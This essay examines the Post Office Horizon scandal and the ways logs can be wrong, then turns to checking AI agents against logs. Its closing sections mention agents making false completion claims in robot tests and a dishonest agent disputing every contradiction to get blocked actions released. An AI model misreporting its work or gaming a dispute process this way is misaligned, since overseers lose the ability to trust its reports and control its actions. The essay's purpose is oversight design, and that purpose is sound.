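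Subpostmasters could not dispute a figure within Horizon, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). They could phone a helpline, but the Post Office still treated any shortfall as an undisputed debt and made them pay it from their own money or future income. Some could neither explain nor pay a shortfall, so they hid it by declaring cash they didn't have. This was a crime and put false entries into the accounts.

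### Which defects and gaps the High Court found

Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 items from 1999 to 2018, not all of which affected branch accounts. By the Court of Appeal's count, Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect the accounts and evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect. The Callendar Square bug had effects in the original version of Horizon from 2000 to 2010. The online version replaced it in 2010 and had the Dalmellington bug until 2015 and a group of "recovery issues" until 2018.

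Two other faults show how the companies responded to reports. Around 2000, subpostmasters complained of "phantom" sales that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw such transactions, but Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, still blamed the operators. In 2010, the Receipts and Payments Mismatch bug made about 40 branches appear to balance when they might have had a loss or a gain. According to an internal note, the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon" for later discrepancies.

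Fraser also found gaps in the records that people would have needed to investigate a dispute:

- The audit store, which held a record of every keystroke in a branch, had both missing and duplicate entries.
- Until about 2017, Fujitsu lacked proper logs of how its staff used their most powerful access rights.
- Fujitsu kept no central count of the faults that subpostmasters' complaints had uncovered.
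- For most of Horizon's life, there were no figures on how many corrections the Post Office had issued because of discrepancies, or how many disputes over corrections subpostmasters had won.

The audit data had gaps, but Fraser considered it the best available evidence of what had happened in a branch. The Post Office had to request the data from Fujitsu, which charged for requests, and didn't consult the full data before deciding how to handle a discrepancy. Instead, it relied on management reports that Fraser found confusing, contradictory and sometimes wrong.

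The judgment has limits. The experts on both sides agreed that the version in use since 2017 was far more robust. Fraser left later trials to decide which individual losses came from a bug, but the parties settled before any took place, so nobody knows how many of the shortfalls were false.

### From a shortfall to a conviction

In April 2021, the Court of Appeal (2021) quashed the convictions of 39 former subpostmasters and branch staff and rejected three other appeals. The Post Office, which had brought the prosecutions itself, had argued that those three cases did not depend on Horizon's data. In the other 39, the data were the only evidence that money was missing. The judges concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by making the accused show that no loss had occurred, while withholding what it knew about Horizon's faults.

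In Josephine Hamilton's case, for example, Horizon showed a shortfall of £36,644.89 at her branch. She had called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times in less than three years, and the Post Office's investigator reported that there was no evidence of theft. The Post Office still threatened to pursue a theft charge unless she repaid the money, and refused to accept a guilty plea to false accounting if she blamed the software. It had her audit data on a disc, but nobody examined the data for faults.

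The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, the inquiry estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted and considers it a real possibility that 13 suicides were connected to Horizon. *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the Post Office's leaders should have known about the faults. The volume deals mainly with the harm and the compensation, and the inquiry's website still featured it as the latest report in July 2026, so the 2019 judgment remains the main source on the software.

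In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing further convictions. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026) reports that the law quashed 611 convictions and that about £1.44 billion in compensation had been paid by the end of January 2026. It also reports new evidence of problems with Capture, the accounting system used before Horizon.

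### How logs go wrong

A log can be wrong in at least five ways, and Horizon had four of them. The example of a wrong clock is invented.

| Fault | Example | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty software | the mismatch bug made a branch appear to balance | a comparison with a separate record |
| Wrong clock | a clock an hour slow makes a late payment look punctual | a comparison with another clock |
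| Duplicate or dropped entries | the audit store had both | numbered entries and test events |
| Wrong actor | Fujitsu could insert a transaction that looked like the subpostmaster's | a separate identity for everyone with access |
| Later alteration | Fujitsu could edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge | a hash chain with a copy kept elsewhere |

Dropped entries can affect many customers at once, as when Microsoft lost security logs in September 2024. A company that didn't know about the missing logs could wrongly accuse an employee of lying about having signed in.

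An entry that names the wrong actor is harder to detect than a missing entry because nothing looks incomplete. According to Fraser, the experts agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access to support the system. The remedy is therefore to record changes made through that access under the name of the person who makes them. A correction should be a new entry that refers to the old one, as in Gray's account of bookkeeping, and the branch should receive notice of it.

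### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain can reveal later alterations because each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before. A simple version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the new amount, divides the result by 97 and keeps the remainder. For three sales, this gives:

| Entry | Sale | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | remainder of (7 × 0 + 120) / 97 | 23 |
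| 2 | £45 | remainder of (7 × 23 + 45) / 97 | 12 |
| 3 | £300 | remainder of (7 × 12 + 300) / 97 | 93 |

If someone later changes the second sale to £54, its fingerprint becomes 21 and the third becomes 59. Neither matches its stored value, which reveals the change. This simple formula is easy to cheat, since a sale of £142 would also give the second entry a fingerprint of 12. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same fingerprint.

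Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. They can also delete the third entry, because the first two form a valid chain on their own. To detect either change, someone they don't control needs a copy of the last fingerprint, 93.

A hash chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Suppose a bug records the £300 sale twice. The fourth entry gets the fingerprint 78, and the chain passes every test. The software calculates that the till should hold £765, but it holds £465, so the subpostmaster appears to be £300 short. A transaction that Fujitsu added under a subpostmaster's name would also fit into the chain. If the software never records a sale, the chain has no gap where the entry should be. Signed receipts have the same weakness if the system that signs them is faulty.

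### Separate records and planted events

The first defence is to deny the agent write access to the log. In the Horizon case, the bigger risk came from the company that ran the log, so the same rule has to apply to operators and administrators. If they need access for repairs, another party should hold the record of what they did.

The second defence is a record from a separate source. In February 2016, thieves stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank by sending false payment orders over SWIFT, the network that banks use for payment messages. Their malware deleted traces of the orders from the bank's own database and interfered with the printed confirmations. SWIFT then began offering banks daily reports of their messages, which it compiles from its own records and delivers through a separate channel. Malware on a bank's payment computers can't alter those reports, so staff can check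 the bank's records against them.

The banks and other companies whose services the branches sold kept their own data, so some Horizon transactions had a separate record. Fraser found that comparing the records was largely automated, though not throughout Horizon's life. If the records differed, staff made manual fixes or sent the branch a correction. In many years, the Post Office issued more than 100,000 corrections, which Fraser took as support for his finding that the accounts were at real risk of error. A stamp sold for cash normally has no outside record.

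Even double-entry books need to be checked against a second source. An expert quoted in Fraser's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6)* (2019) explains that double-entry bookkeeping quickly exposes a mistake in a single column, because the totals no longer balance. But if software records both sides of a cash delivery twice, the totals still balance. Comparing the books with the actual cash shows that something is wrong, but not whether the error is in the books or the till.

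The third defence is to plant test events. Every day, a program could make a few labelled sales of one penny and check that each appears exactly once, with the right time and the right actor. If the log drops a share m of all events at random, the chance that at least one of n planted events goes missing is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

With 300 planted events, the test has a 95% chance of detecting a log that loses 1% of its entries, but only a 26% chance if the log loses 0.1%. Many faults aren't random, however. A bug that appears only when the connection fails during a sale will never affect a test sale on a working connection, so the tests should include interrupted sales, repeated key presses and restarts.

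### Weighing a report against a log

If a report and a log conflict, the more reliable one is more likely to be right, but the answer depends on both error rates. Let a be the share of cases in which the log is wrong and b the share in which the report is wrong. If the errors are independent and exactly one of the two is wrong, the chance that it is the log is

a × (1 − b) / (a × (1 − b) + b × (1 − a)).

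Suppose 12,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, or 144,000 in total. The software creates a large false shortfall in one account in 2,000, and in one account in 1,000 a subpostmaster denies a real shortfall. Each year, subpostmasters would then dispute about 72 false shortfalls and 144 real ones. The log is right in 99.95% of accounts but wrong in a third of the disputes. Prosecuting everyone who disputes a shortfall would put about 72 innocent people on trial each year.

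A known fault can make the log more likely to be wrong than the report. If a bug is creating false shortfalls in 2% of accounts at a group of branches, the log is wrong in about 95% of the disputes there. So the list of known faults matters a great deal to anyone accused on the basis of a log. Fujitsu kept such a list, but as far as the Court of Appeal knew, the Post Office had not disclosed it in any of the 42 prosecutions.

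When an AI agent's report conflicts with the log, the log will often be more likely to be right. If a quarter of an agent's completion claims are false, as in the robot tests, and one log entry in 1,000 is wrong, then the log is wrong in only about 0.3% of conflicts. But the operator has to measure both rates. If it assumes that the log is never wrong, then a is zero and the formula always gives the result that the report is false. The Post Office went further and cited its past convictions as evidence that Horizon was reliable, although those convictions had relied on the same assumption.

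### Stop, inquire and let the reporter answer

A contradiction should therefore stop the next step without deciding who is at fault. For a deletion, this means keeping the original. For a disputed shortfall, it also means not demanding the money, because a demand treats the log as proven. An inquiry could then work as follows:

1. The system marks the entry as disputed and preserves the raw log, the software version and the list of known faults.
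2. The reporter sees the entries and can add an explanation or other evidence, such as a till receipt or a photo.
3. Someone who neither made the report nor runs the log compares both with a third source and looks for similar complaints.
4. If the log was wrong, its operator adds a correcting entry. If the report was wrong, someone repairs the work. If neither is clear, the verdict stays "undetermined".
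5. The operator counts the result towards the error rates of the log and the reporter.

A dishonest or badly trained agent could dispute every contradiction, so a dispute should only add evidence to the file and never release the blocked action. A company with thousands of contradictions a day also can't have people investigate them all. Software can query the source first, then pass people the cases that remain open and a random sample of those it has closed. Without that sample, nobody would notice a fault shared by the software and the log.

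The inquiry also has to be safe for the reporter. Subpostmasters who reported a shortfall they couldn't explain risked losing their savings and their branch, so they had a strong reason to hide it. If a system always punishes the reporter for a mismatch, people will learn to report whatever the log shows, and the operator will lose the reports that could have revealed the log's faults.
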